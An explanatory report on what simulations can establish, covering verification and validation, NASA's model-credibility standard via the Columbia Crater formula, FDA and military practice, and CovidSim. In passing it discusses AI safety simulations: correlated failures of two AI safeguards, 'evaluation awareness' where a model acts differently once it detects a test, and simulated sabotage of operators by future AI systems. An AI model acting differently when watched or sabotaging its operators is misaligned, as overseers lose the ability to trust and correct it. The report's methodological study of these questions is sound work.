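# What simulations of AI deployment and escalation can and cannot establish

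## Verification, validation and what a simulation stands for

A computer simulation is a model of a system, written as a program and run forward to see what it produces. Engineers simulate rockets and floods, economists simulate markets, and researchers now simulate situations in which artificial intelligence might do harm. In some of these simulations, a language model (an AI system trained on text that produces text and, with tools, actions) plays a head of state in a nuclear crisis or works for an invented company. In others, AI agents run a shop or attack a mock corporate network. As in other fields, researchers use simulations because the real event is rare, dangerous or still in the future, and because a program can repeat the same scenario many times with one detail changed.

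A simulation's output is a fact about a program. Whether it is also a fact about the world depends on two kinds of checking. Verification checks that the code does what its developers intended, and validation checks that the model matches the real system well enough for a stated use. The two words mean much the same in everyday English, as Rykiel noted in *Testing ecological models* (1996), so modellers have had to give them separate meanings by convention.

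Validation compares a model with what modellers call a referent, which is the real thing the simulation represents, together with the data about it. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) also allows a similar system or a more detailed simulation to serve as the referent, but then it matters how closely the substitute resembles the system of interest. Validation also needs a context of use, meaning the question the result will answer and the decision it will inform. For example, a flood model good enough to rank two dam designs may be useless for setting an insurance premium.

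### Sargent's scheme

The most widely taught way of organising these checks comes from Robert Sargent of Syracuse University. Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, starts from three objects. The problem entity is the system, policy or situation under study, which need not exist yet. The conceptual model is the set of equations, rules or diagrams that represents it for one particular study. The computerized model is the program that implements the conceptual model. Four checks connect them:

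1. Conceptual model validation examines whether the theories and assumptions are correct, and whether the representation is reasonable for the purpose. Where data from the real system exist, the modeller should test the assumptions against them. Independence is one of Sargent's own examples of an assumption to test.
2. Computerized model verification examines whether the program implements the conceptual model. Typical methods are explaining the code line by line to colleagues, following a single item through the program, and trying inputs whose correct output is already known.
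3. Operational validation examines whether the output is accurate enough for the purpose, across the whole range of conditions in which someone intends to use the model.
4. Data validity concerns the data behind the other checks: whether they are appropriate, accurate and sufficient. Sargent is gloomy here, and concedes that not much can be done to establish that data are correct beyond collecting them carefully and screening for outliers.

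A failure at the third check may come from the assumptions, the code or the data, and after any repair the modeller has to repeat the earlier checks. Sargent recommends setting the required accuracy before model building starts, or very soon after, and judging validity separately for each question the model will be used to answer. The development team often decides for itself whether its model is valid, but Sargent prefers to leave that decision to the users or, for large or high-risk projects, to an independent third party.

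When modellers can observe the real system, they compare the simulation's outputs with observations under several sets of conditions. Otherwise, they can only explore the model's behaviour, compare it with other models, and ask experts whether the output looks plausible, a check known as face validity. According to Sargent, modellers usually cannot have very high confidence in a model of a system they cannot observe.

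### Two safeguards

A simulation can pass one check and fail another. Suppose a company has two safeguards against harmful actions by its AI system, and each misses 10% of failures. The company wants to know what share of failures will get past both. Its modeller assumes that the safeguards err independently, writes a program that draws simulated failures at random, and gets 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%.

Suppose the programmer had added the two miss rates instead of multiplying them, so that the program returned 20%. That is a verification fault, and the programmer can find it without knowing anything about the real safeguards. If one miss rate is set to zero and the other is left at 10%, nothing should get past both safeguards, but the faulty program returns 10%. If both are set to 60%, it returns 120%, which is impossible because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

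Suppose instead that the code is correct, but in reality both safeguards miss the same 8% of failures, and each misses a further 2% of its own. Then 8% of failures get past both, and the program still returns 1%. This is a validation fault, and debugging won't find it because the code correctly implements a false assumption. The correct calculation multiplies the first safeguard's miss rate by the chance that the second misses *given that the first has missed*, which is 0.10 × 0.80. The independence assumption replaces the 0.80 with 0.10.

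This case is plausible. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, among the main ways groups of AI agents fail. Two safeguards that run on the same language model are an obvious candidate for this kind of failure.

Running more simulations does not correct the estimate. After 1,000 simulated failures, the 95% confidence interval around 1% runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%, and after a million it runs from 0.98% to 1.02%. The estimate is still wrong, so a reader who mistook the narrower interval for greater accuracy would be more misled by the larger study.

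Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to account for everything that could make a computed number differ from the true one. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) lists four usual sources of uncertainty: uncertain inputs, the discrepancy between the model and reality even at the model's best settings, a limited number of runs, and errors in the code or the numerical solution. Running the model a million times reduces only the uncertainty from limited runs, while the problem with the 1% lies entirely in the discrepancy between the model and reality.

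Sensitivity analysis, the study of how the output changes as the inputs change, would not necessarily catch the problem either. If the modeller varies each safeguard's miss rate between 8% and 12%, the result ranges from 0.64% to 1.44%. It looks robust, meaning that it survives changes to the set-up that should not matter. But the program has no setting for overlap between the safeguards, so varying its settings cannot reveal that overlap matters. If the modeller adds one and varies the second safeguard's chance of missing what the first missed from 10% to 100%, the result ranges from 1% to 10%. This wider range is much less reassuring but more useful, because the company now knows to measure the overlap.

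Suppose the company does so and finds that 80 of 1,000 logged failures got past both safeguards. The modeller sets the overlap to 0.80, and the program now returns 8%. This is calibration, which means adjusting a model's settings until its output fits known data. The match with the log doesn't validate the model, because the modeller chose the overlap to produce it. Validation would require testing the model against failures that weren't used to calibrate it.

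Even a good match on fresh failures validates a model only for failures like those in the log. A model's domain of validation is the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with reality, and the edges of that range are often hard to find. In an example from the National Research Council, a simple model of gravity and air resistance has to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. Its constants were fitted to drops of a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from up to 60 metres. The height is outside the tested range. The softball seems to be inside it, since its size and density lie between those of the other three balls, but it also differs in surface smoothness, which affects drag. The Council says that how far to widen the error bars for such differences is an open research question, and that when a model has many inputs instead of two or three, almost every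 new case lies outside the tested region in some respect.

### Whether validation is possible at all

In a well-known paper, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that talk of validating models is misconceived. They were writing about models of groundwater and of nuclear-waste sites such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Government agencies wanted to call these models "verified" or "validated". By verifying a model, they mean proving it true, which is a much stronger claim than having checked its code, and they hold that nobody can do this for a model of a natural system.

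Their main reason is that such systems are open. One can prove a result in a closed system, such as mathematics, where the symbols mean what the author stipulates. A model of an aquifer also depends on measurements that are always incomplete, averages over scales that nobody has measured, and background assumptions that may fail. In their example, someone says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker goes out because of a death in the family. The statement honestly described the speaker's intention, but it was incomplete, as any statement about an open system will be.

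A model can match the data and still be wrong, because other models could match equally well. Concluding that a model is correct because it matches the data is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, there are two possible explanations for why both safeguards miss the same 8% of failures. In the first, they share a blind spot. In the second, they have no common blind spot, but the second safeguard can see the first one's verdict and copies it 78% of the time. Both explanations produce identical logs, in which both safeguards miss 8% of failures and each alone misses another 2%. But if the company hid the first verdict from the second safeguard, the share missed by both would stay at 8% under the first explanation and fall to 1% under the second. Errors can also cancel. A modeller who wrongly put each miss rate at 28% and wrongly assumed independence would get 7.8%, very near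 the true figure.

Oreskes and colleagues support their logical argument by citing a review of five groundwater studies in which researchers checked how the models' forecasts had turned out. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, though models of this kind often reproduce the past well. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that agreement with data confirms a model only partly and by degrees, and that models are chiefly useful for guiding further study and challenging what people already believe.

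The standard reply is that this refutes something few modellers should be claiming. For Rykiel, validation shows that a model meets stated performance requirements and is therefore acceptable for its intended use, not that it is true. On this view, the common failing is that modellers never state the requirements. Parker (2020) takes the reply further in *Model Evaluation*, arguing that it makes little sense to ask whether data confirm *the model*, because most models contain assumptions that everyone knows to be false. Worse, someone who believes the data have confirmed a model will tend to trust its untested outputs too. Modellers can instead test whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker's example is a model of storm surges along the US coast. It is adequate if forecasters at the National Hurricane Center, using it in their normal way and in a climate like today's,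 would very likely be right about whether the water will pass a danger level in the next 48 hours. If the user, method, climate or question changes, modellers have to show adequacy again.

Oreskes and colleagues had already observed that calling a model adequate for complying with a regulation leaves open whether the regulation is adequate. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises a different worry, that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good standard for evaluating datasets when one group produces the data and another uses them. Published simulations can have the same problem, since the people who quote a result are seldom the people who built the model and may have a quite different purpose.

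The reply does seem right about the word "validation", and this report uses it in Rykiel's and Parker's sense from here on. But the reply does not refute the logical points, and it is most convincing where predictions can be checked repeatedly against outcomes. For example, the National Research Council compares two ways of forecasting the next day's high temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. Nine times in ten, the National Weather Service's forecast was within 6°F of the actual high, while a forecast of the same high as today was only within 14°F. With such a record, one can judge whether a method is adequate by counting how often its forecasts are close enough. No such record exists for how often an AI system would sabotage its operators five years from now, and a modest definition of validation does not supply one.

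### Two ways to put an AI system in a simulation

Simulations that involve language models come in two kinds, with different referents.

In one kind of simulation, language models stand in for people or institutions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which language models play AI companies, funders and a regulator over 40 monthly rounds, while simple rules govern the consumers. When the simulated makers of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, kept their test items private, the gap between test scores and user satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks and widened on a few. The simulation stands for the conduct of real companies, funders and regulators, and only records of that conduct could validate the result. Dave and colleagues do not claim to have validated it. They describe their simulation as a generator of hypotheses and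 say that its structure partly defines the gap it measures.

In the other kind, the AI system is real and only its surroundings are artificial. Engineers have long tested hardware this way, and NASA uses the word "stimulation" for feeding artificial signals to real equipment to see how it responds. A company runs this kind of test when it gives its actual model a fictional inbox and watches what it does. Only the inbox's realism is in doubt, and it can be checked by comparing the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in real use. Unlike a pressure gauge, however, a language model may pick up clues that the situation is staged and act differently because of them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it. Reid and colleagues recommend approaching real use in stages, increasing exposure to actual consequences at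 each stage and comparing observations from operation with the simulated results.

The same transcript can be evidence about people or about the language model itself. If a model playing a president orders a missile strike, that might bear on how presidents behave, which we would check against human decisions. It might instead bear on how the model would behave as a president's adviser, and we would then need to compare it with the model's conduct in that job. A match in one comparison doesn't establish a match in the other. Official guidance is of limited help with either. For example, the FDA's *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023) covers physics-based models and excludes those based on machine learning.

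### Kinds of claim

How much validation a result needs depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. Five kinds of conclusion recur in research on AI risk.

- An existence claim is that a system did something at least once under stated conditions. One well-documented run is enough, provided that a bug in the set-up did not produce the behaviour.
- A comparison within one set-up is that some outcome was more common under one condition than under another, with everything else held fixed. Here extra runs do help, because the claim is about the simulation itself.
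- A mechanism claim is about why an outcome occurs. It takes an experiment on which the rival explanations disagree, such as hiding the first safeguard's verdict from the second.
- A rate claim is about how often something happens in real use. It needs data from real use, or test cases drawn so as to resemble it, and it holds only within the domain of validation.
- A forecast is about a time or a set of conditions that nobody has yet observed. It needs whatever a rate claim needs, plus some reason to think that the match will last, ideally a record of earlier forecasts that came true.

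Establishing one of these claims does not necessarily establish the ones before it. Rykiel points out that a model with the wrong mechanism can still predict well, so modellers may validate it as a predictor and reject it as an explanation. Conversely, an experiment can establish why a system misbehaved in a test without showing how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

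## The foam-strike model used on Columbia, and the standards for model credibility

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers had about two weeks to judge whether the wing would survive the heat of re-entry, and they relied partly on a formula called Crater. On 1 February the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, concluded that the engineers had used Crater far outside the conditions for which it had been validated. A follow-up review to the inquiry led to the standard NASA now uses to judge simulations.

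### A formula fitted to small debris

No camera had a clear view of the impact. Working from film, analysts at Boeing, a NASA contractor, put the foam's size at either 20 × 20 × 2 inches or 20 × 16 × 6 inches and its speed at about 511 miles per hour. These estimates later proved remarkably accurate. An engineer then entered them into Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside:

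p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V₀)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of penetration. L, d and ρ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, V is its speed at right angles to the tile, and V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and T are the tile's compressive strength and density. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted the formula for shuttle tiles from a 1966 equation for micrometeoroids hitting Apollo spacecraft. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments.

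Those experiments covered a narrow range. Engineers dropped ice on tiles in 1978 and fired foam at them in 1979 and 1999, but no projectile was larger than 3 cubic inches, and the targets were single tiles rather than groups of tiles installed as on the shuttle. Nobody tested larger debris, because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle. Within this range, Crater predicted deeper damage than the tests produced, so engineers regarded it as conservative. They normally used it before a launch to decide whether ice on the fuel tank was a threat.

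The Board put the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The larger of Boeing's two estimates would make it 640 times. An analyst who checked the inputs one at a time might have missed how extreme this was, because the foam's density, speed and length-to-diameter ratio were all within the formula's stated limits. Only its diameter, 6 inches, exceeded the limit, which was 2 inches. But the formula makes depth proportional to diameter when the other terms stay fixed. At the same speed and density, and against the same tile, it predicts that the foam would go about eleven times as deep as the largest test cylinder, but no experiment had shown that real tiles behave this way.

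Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tile. Damage that deep might let hot gas reach the aluminium airframe during re-entry and burn through it. The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth of penetration in the calibration tests, and because the formula left out the lower layer of each tile, which is denser and much stronger than the fragile outer part.

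The point about the lower layer was physically sound, but it didn't establish how much shallower the real damage would be. The appeal to the calibration tests was weaker. Those tests showed Crater overestimating damage from projectiles of 3 cubic inches or less, and nobody knew whether it would do the same for one 400 times larger. The engineers had corrected an estimate from outside the model's validated range with a rule that hadn't been validated there either, so they had as much reason to distrust the reassuring result as the alarming one they started with.

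The analysts had a separate formula for the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon panels, not tiles. The formula had been calibrated in 1984 with cylinders of ice less than an inch across, and it predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of the 15 scenarios for the foam's path, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged, without a calculation, that even this impact would not penetrate a panel. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but no one analyzed the panels further.

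The accident shows that either formula could give little support to a judgement that the shuttle was safe. It doesn't confirm Crater's prediction about the tiles, because the fatal breach was in the leading edge, according to the summary of the Board's findings in Spaceflight Now.

Several people could have caught the problem. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and doubted that it applied to such a large object, but did not consult the more experienced Boeing staff in California who had handled these analyses until that month. More general physics codes could deal with larger projectiles, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them, because of the time needed to check them against data. Mission managers never received a full account of the assumptions. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, which might have made the extrapolation unnecessary, but managers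 declined to request them.

### How NASA now grades a simulation

NASA issued the first full version of its *Standard for Models and Simulations* in 2008 and the current one, NASA-STD-7009B, in March 2024. Under most of its 43 requirements, a project must record or report something, such as the model's assumptions, its domain of validation or its known defects. Projects must follow the standard only where NASA formally adopts it, but NASA strongly recommends it for any simulation that supports a critical decision.

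The higher the stakes, the more strictly a project should follow the standard. NASA suggests judging the stakes with a criticality assessment, which rates decision consequence and influence on five-point scales. Decision consequence is the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. For people, the top rating, "catastrophic", means death or permanent disability. Influence is how much the decision relies on the simulation. It is negligible when there are ample data from the real system, and "controlling" when the decision-maker has no other information.

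The ratings for consequence and influence form a grid of 25 cells. NASA regards simulations in six of them as clear candidates for full compliance. In these cells, the consequence is catastrophic and the influence at least moderate, both are at least significant, or the consequence is moderate but the simulation controls the decision. In ten cells there is no pressing need to comply, and in the other nine the project's managers decide together with NASA's technical authority. The evidence required should rise with both ratings, because an error in a simulation does harm only to the extent that people rely on the simulation and the decision matters. On Columbia the consequence was catastrophic, and the influence was arguably moderate or higher, since engineers had data on tile damage from earlier flights but none from a comparable impact.

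The project then grades its evidence on eleven factors. Five of them concern the model's capability, and the developers assess these by the time they release it:

- the pedigree of the data used to build the model, meaning where the data came from and how good they are
- verification
- validation
- technical review during development
- management of the development process

The other six concern a particular set of results, and the project assesses them whenever it uses the model:

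- use assessment, which compares the new use with the permitted uses and with earlier ones
- the pedigree of the inputs
- characterization of the uncertainty in the results
- robustness, meaning how well the analysts know which inputs the results are sensitive to
- technical review of the analysis
- management of the process during use

Earlier versions of the standard assessed the two groups together. Separating them suits a case like Crater, which worked adequately for ice but gave unreliable results for a large block of foam.

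Each factor has five levels, from 0 for insufficient evidence to 4 for the best available. The definitions for verification and validation are, in slightly simplified form:

| Level | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reliable practices show that the whole program correctly implements the model. All model errors meet the project's requirements. | Results match measurements of the real system in its operating environment, for all outputs and across the whole range of operation. |
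| 3 | Rigorous practices show the same. All important errors meet the requirements. | Results match measurements of the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs and across a significant part of the range. |
| 2 | Documented practices show that all parts of the program correctly implement the model. Most of the important errors meet the requirements. | Results match measurements from a representative system, for at least some important outputs and at points within the range. |
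| 1 | Informal checks, with some evidence of success. | The developers have stated the problem clearly, and the conceptual model is correct and sufficient for it. |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence. | Insufficient evidence. |

From level 2 upwards, a more detailed simulation may replace measurements if it meets the conditions for the same level itself. A project must satisfy every condition of a level to claim it. On validation, a model must meet the conditions for level 1 before it can score higher, so a good match with data does not make up for a faulty conceptual model. NASA also warns against combining the scores, because strong verification cannot offset weak validation.

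The validation levels are easier to apply than the verification levels. An outsider can check what the developers compared the model with and how much of the range they covered, which is what distinguishes one validation level from another. The verification levels depend partly on the difference between "documented", "rigorous" and "reliable" practices, which two assessors could easily disagree about.

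NASA requires analysts who use a model outside its domain of validation to attach a warning, called a placard, to the results. They must state which limit they exceeded and by how much, and assess the effect on the results. For Crater, the placard might have read: "Diameter 6 inches, limit 2. Volume 1,200 cubic inches, largest tested 3. Effect on accuracy unknown." Anyone reporting results to decision-makers must also describe the qualifications of the people who produced them, and either estimate the uncertainty or state plainly that no estimate exists. NASA also recommends passing on dissenting technical opinions. Each of these rules addresses something that went wrong in January 2003.

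### Crater's scores

The following scores for Crater's tile prediction are an illustration of how the levels work, not an official assessment.

Crater scores 0 on validation for the foam block. A 2 would be reasonable for small debris, because its predictions had held up in tests on real tile material, erring on the side of caution. But no test had used debris anywhere near the size of the foam block. Even a 1 requires a conceptual model sufficient for the problem, and the engineers themselves thought Crater's was insufficient. They discounted its output partly because it left out the strong lower layer of the tile.

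The inputs deserve a 1 for pedigree. Their source was clear, since they came from film of the actual impact, but they were hurried estimates. Level 2 requires formal documentation of most inputs and at least a rough estimate of the uncertainty in all of them. An assessor could argue for a 2 because the two sets of dimensions gave a range. The inputs turned out to be good, but they can still score low because the score reflects what the team could show at the time.

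The analysis also scores 1 for uncertainty. The team knew that the size of the foam and the place where it struck were uncertain, and treated the location as crucial because some areas, such as the seals around the landing-gear doors, were more vulnerable. But it did not use these uncertainties to estimate a range for the predicted damage, as level 2 would require. The largest uncertainty was whether the formula worked at all for such an object, but a team can reach level 1 by considering only uncertainty in the inputs.

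Robustness is the hardest to score. The formula shows how the predicted depth changes with each input, which might justify a 2. A 1 seems fairer, because NASA's definition concerns the sensitivity of results *for the real system*, and nobody knew whether real tiles would respond to a large block of foam as the formula implied. The analysts could also have varied every input without learning anything about the missing lower layer, just as the modeller of the two safeguards could not discover their overlap by varying their miss rates.

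Scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1 would have shown the managers that the analysis gave no grounds for believing the wing was intact, even though the scores could not establish that it had a hole. With seven lives at stake, this lack of evidence was a strong reason to get the photographs.

### AI models, similar systems and permitted uses

The *Handbook for Models and Simulations* (NASA, 2026) explains how to apply the standard, and the latest edition, approved in February 2026, has a section on AI. An AI system may be the model itself, supply the inputs to another model, or automate part of the work. The standard should apply in most cases where an AI system predicts how a real system will respond. It is less applicable to AI systems that do other things, and the handbook gives chatbots, image generators and note-taking programs as examples.

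Assessing an AI model is much like assessing any other statistical model. The developers should explain where the training data came from and how they built and trained the model, and they should test it on data it was not trained on. The handbook emphasizes the data most. There should be enough data to fit every parameter with adequate confidence, and the data should cover abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. The developers should also check whether the model has learned coincidental patterns and whether the data are "too clean", which would leave the model unable to cope with noisy real-world inputs.

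Outsiders cannot make these checks on many AI systems. Companies often keep the training data private, even when they release a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). NASA acknowledges that this may make evaluation "difficult or impossible".

A language model that plays a president in a simulated crisis is a chatbot by design, and NASA at one point describes generative AI tools as mostly outside the handbook's scope. But if researchers use the model to predict what real presidents would do, they are using it for the kind of work to which NASA says the standard should apply. It is more sensible to decide whether the standard applies by how the model is used, which means the researchers should provide the same evidence as the makers of any other predictive model. NASA probably did not have such simulations in mind, and researchers have since designed audits specifically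 for them.

The handbook also covers cases where the referent only resembles the real system. The evidence may come from part of the system, from the whole system in an artificial environment, or from the system in actual use. Reviewers should ask how the model, the referent and the real system differ from one another, and should examine the referent data as rigorously as the model. They should also set the required accuracy beforehand, as Sargent also advised, so that neither the results nor a shortage of time or money influences it.

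One of the handbook's more favourable examples is a model that predicts how much power the International Space Station's solar panels will produce when other parts of the station shade them. The model simplifies the station's geometry, but its developers could compare its output with measurements and video from the station. NASA rates the validation at level 4. The station is already in orbit, shadows cross its panels repeatedly, and instruments record the current each time. Few of the systems that interest AI safety researchers can be observed this easily.

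NASA distinguishes five descriptions of a model's use so that people don't use it in ways nobody has checked. The intended use is what the developers build the model for, and the permissible use is what the completed tests support. A proposed use is what someone now wants to do with the model. It becomes an accepted use if it compares well with the permissible use, and the actual use is what the analysts did. Crater's intended and permissible uses concerned small debris, mostly ice, but the proposed use concerned a large block of foam. When there is such a gap, a project must either narrow the proposed use or knowingly proceed at risk. The engineers proceeded in 2003, but the Board says they did not fully understand how much using Crater this way compromised their predictions.

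NASA allows developers to extend a model's domain of validation, and with it the model's permissible uses, if later measurements confirm a prediction the model made outside that domain. This gives a project a reason to record predictions before the outcome is known, even those it cannot yet rely on.

### Medical devices and military models

Regulators of medical devices apply the same principle. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computer models of these devices that, according to NASA, adapts several concepts from the NASA standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on V&V 40 in its 2023 guidance.

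A manufacturer first states the context of use, including the model's exact role in answering the question. It then assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. For example, a manufacturer might simulate how a new heart pump damages red blood cells. If it uses the simulation only to choose which pump speeds to test in the laboratory, those tests will expose most of the simulation's errors. If the simulation replaces the tests, and the pump will stay in patients for years, an error could kill someone. The second use needs far more evidence, even if the code is identical.

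NASA uses its grid mainly to decide whether the full standard should apply, although the result also informs the levels that a project aims for. Under V&V 40, the manufacturer uses model risk directly to set a goal for each credibility factor, and must justify the choice. Some of these factors concern what V&V 40 calls applicability, which is how relevant the validation tests are to the context of use. Applicability would have been the right thing to ask about with Crater, because the formula had done well in real tests, but those tests had little relevance to the decision about Columbia.

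The US Defense Department adds a third step to verification and validation: accreditation, an official decision that a model and its data are acceptable for a specific purpose. A missile defence simulation accredited for training operators has to be accredited again before it is used to estimate how many missiles would get through. The department publishes standard templates for the plans and reports, and NASA recommends these templates as a starting point for its own projects.

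Accreditation has an advantage over NASA's scores because an identifiable official accepts responsibility for a particular use of a model. The scores can circulate without anyone having decided whether they are good enough. But an official decision protects people only if someone notices when the use changes. Crater had a certification of a kind for a very limited set of impacts, and Boeing had certified the engineer who ran it, but neither certification prevented Crater from being used on the foam strike.

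### When nothing exists to compare with

All three regimes can show that evidence is weak, but none can produce the measurements that a model lacks. Some can also stop a project, since the FDA can reject an application and a military official can refuse accreditation. NASA requires validation but sets no minimum level, so a project with a very low score can comply as long as it reports the score.

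Under NASA's definitions, simulations are generally hardest to validate when decision-makers depend on them most. A simulation has controlling influence when there are no data from the real system in its real environment, none from a similar system in a similar environment, and no other model. But to score 2 or more on validation, its results must match measurements from a representative system or the results of a better simulation. It is therefore hard for a simulation with controlling influence to score above 1.

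An AI developer that simulates sabotage by a future system is in a similar position. It can look for a comparable system already in use, or ask a narrower question that it can answer with existing data. If neither is possible, the rule that evidence should be stronger when the stakes are higher is a reason to give the simulation less influence over the decision, for instance by adopting safeguards that do not depend on the simulation being right.

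For Columbia, the missing evidence was obtainable. Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003) describes an impact test that investigators ran that July, five months after the accident, in which a similar foam strike punched a hole.

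## CovidSim: reproducible code and uncertain forecasts

Nobody can rerun an epidemic under a different policy, so governments facing COVID-19 in early 2020 relied on simulations. The best known is CovidSim, from Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used it in *Report 9* to project deaths and hospital demand in Great Britain and the United States under a range of policies. The report came out on 16 March, a week before the United Kingdom went into lockdown.

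### What the model simulated

CovidSim is an individual-based model, meaning it tracks each simulated person instead of only counting how many are infected. The group had built it to plan for pandemic influenza. It uses census and other data to place people in households, schools and workplaces, and an infected person can pass the virus to contacts there or in the wider community.

The inputs specific to COVID-19 came from a few weeks of data, much of it from China. The team assumed that each case would infect 2.4 others when nobody was immune (R0), and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They estimated that 0.9% of infected people would die, with a 95% credible interval from 0.4% to 1.4%. They calibrated the start of the epidemic so that the model reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March. They also had to assume how people would respond to the policies, for instance that 70% of households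 would comply when told to isolate a member with symptoms.

The team compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic while letting immunity build up, and suppression pushes the number of people each case infects below 1, so that the epidemic shrinks. With R0 at 2.4, the projections for Great Britain were:

| Scenario | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | Over 30 times capacity |
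| Best mitigation: isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Strictest suppression: isolation, quarantine, distancing for everyone, closing schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years, depending on how early the measures start | Within capacity |

The figure of 510,000 deaths depends little on the model's detail. Great Britain had about 65 million inhabitants. If 81% of them caught the virus, as in the simulation, and 0.9% of those died, the toll would be about 470,000. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) called the main conclusions "not especially surprising" in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. The uncertainty is also easy to see, since changing only the death rate, from the low end of its interval to the high end, raises the total from about 230,000 to about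 790,000.

Ferguson and colleagues concluded that "epidemic suppression is the only viable strategy at the current time". *When is Lockdown Justified?* (White, van Basshuysen and Frisch, 2021) reports that SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, then recommended closing schools on 18 March, and that on 23 March the government ordered people to stay at home except for a few permitted purposes. The simulation was influential, but SAGE also had other evidence, including an estimate that the country was two to four weeks behind Italy, where hospitals were close to collapse. Rice and colleagues point out that Imperial had not simulated the lockdown that the government actually imposed.

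### What the code check established

Imperial did not publish its code with the report. The team released a new version after reworking the code with help from Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) reports that software engineers called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess". But John Carmack, a video-game developer who had helped to clean it up, recalled in Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* that the bugs were generally in parts of the program that weren't in use. Untidy code is a reason to look for errors, but it doesn't show that any error changed a result.

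Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, then reran the simulations independently for CODECHECK, a project that tests whether others can reproduce published computations. The certificate of 29 May 2020 records that his output was identical to Ferguson's from the same reworked code and mostly within 5% of the numbers published in March. The differences from the March numbers had three causes: the program no longer gave varying results for the same random seed, the population data were slightly different, and Eglen averaged ten runs where the original report had used one. Rice and colleagues found that total deaths varied by around 5% between runs that differed only in their random numbers, so differences of this size are unremarkable.

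Eglen's check makes it unlikely that Imperial had misreported its output or that the clean-up had altered the results much. It does not verify that the program correctly implements the model, because an error present in both versions would produce the same wrong number in both. Similarly, the program that added the two safeguards' miss rates would return 20% on any computer. The check also provides no evidence about whether 510,000 people would have died. The University of Cambridge said in its announcement that Eglen had not reviewed the epidemiology.

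Another group later obtained the original, unreleased code and reproduced the March results exactly, though only in one cloud-computing environment and not on a Linux machine. This establishes that the published numbers came from that code, but it provides no further evidence about whether they were right.

### How uncertain the output was

Ferguson and colleagues gave a single figure for deaths under each combination of policy and settings. To find out how uncertain these figures were, a group of computational scientists replaced fixed inputs with ranges. CovidSim has 940 input parameters, many of which play no part in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the group explored 60 of them and kept the 19 that proved influential. They treated every value within a parameter's range as equally likely and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two versions of the strictest suppression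 policy.

In one version, with an R0 of 2.4 and the measures starting early, Imperial's original figure was 8,700 deaths. The average over the new runs was almost double that, and a few combinations of inputs gave five or six times as many. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in this version and two-thirds in the other. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) lists them as the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which concerns the biology of the virus, and the delay before cases isolate and the effectiveness of social distancing, which concern people's behaviour.

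The group also measured how much the model amplified uncertainty, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It averaged about 0.20 for the inputs. For predicted deaths it was 0.61 in the first version and 0.39 in the second, or about three times and two times the input average. Amplification of this size doesn't indicate a defective program, because the factor compares the output's spread with that of an average input, and many uncertain inputs contribute to the output. Multiplying just four independent inputs of this kind would double the relative spread. The amplification is still a good reason to give a range when quoting the 8,700 figure.

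Even the wider range was too narrow, because each version fixed R0 and the timing of the measures, and neither allowed for errors in the model's structure. When the group compared its results with recorded UK deaths, the first version's were clearly too low. The second version, with a higher R0 and later measures, came closer, but its deaths still rose too slowly at the start.

### Comparing the projections with events

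Rice and colleagues found that the model could track British deaths well if R0 was between about 3.0 and 3.5, higher than any value Imperial had tried, and if the epidemic had started earlier. To fit the record, they set their runs to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, already more than the 8,700 projected over two years under early, strict suppression. Most of those who died had caught the virus before the measures began. Much of the gap between projected and actual deaths therefore reflects a government acting later in the epidemic than the scenario assumed, and is weak evidence of how well the model handles the measures.

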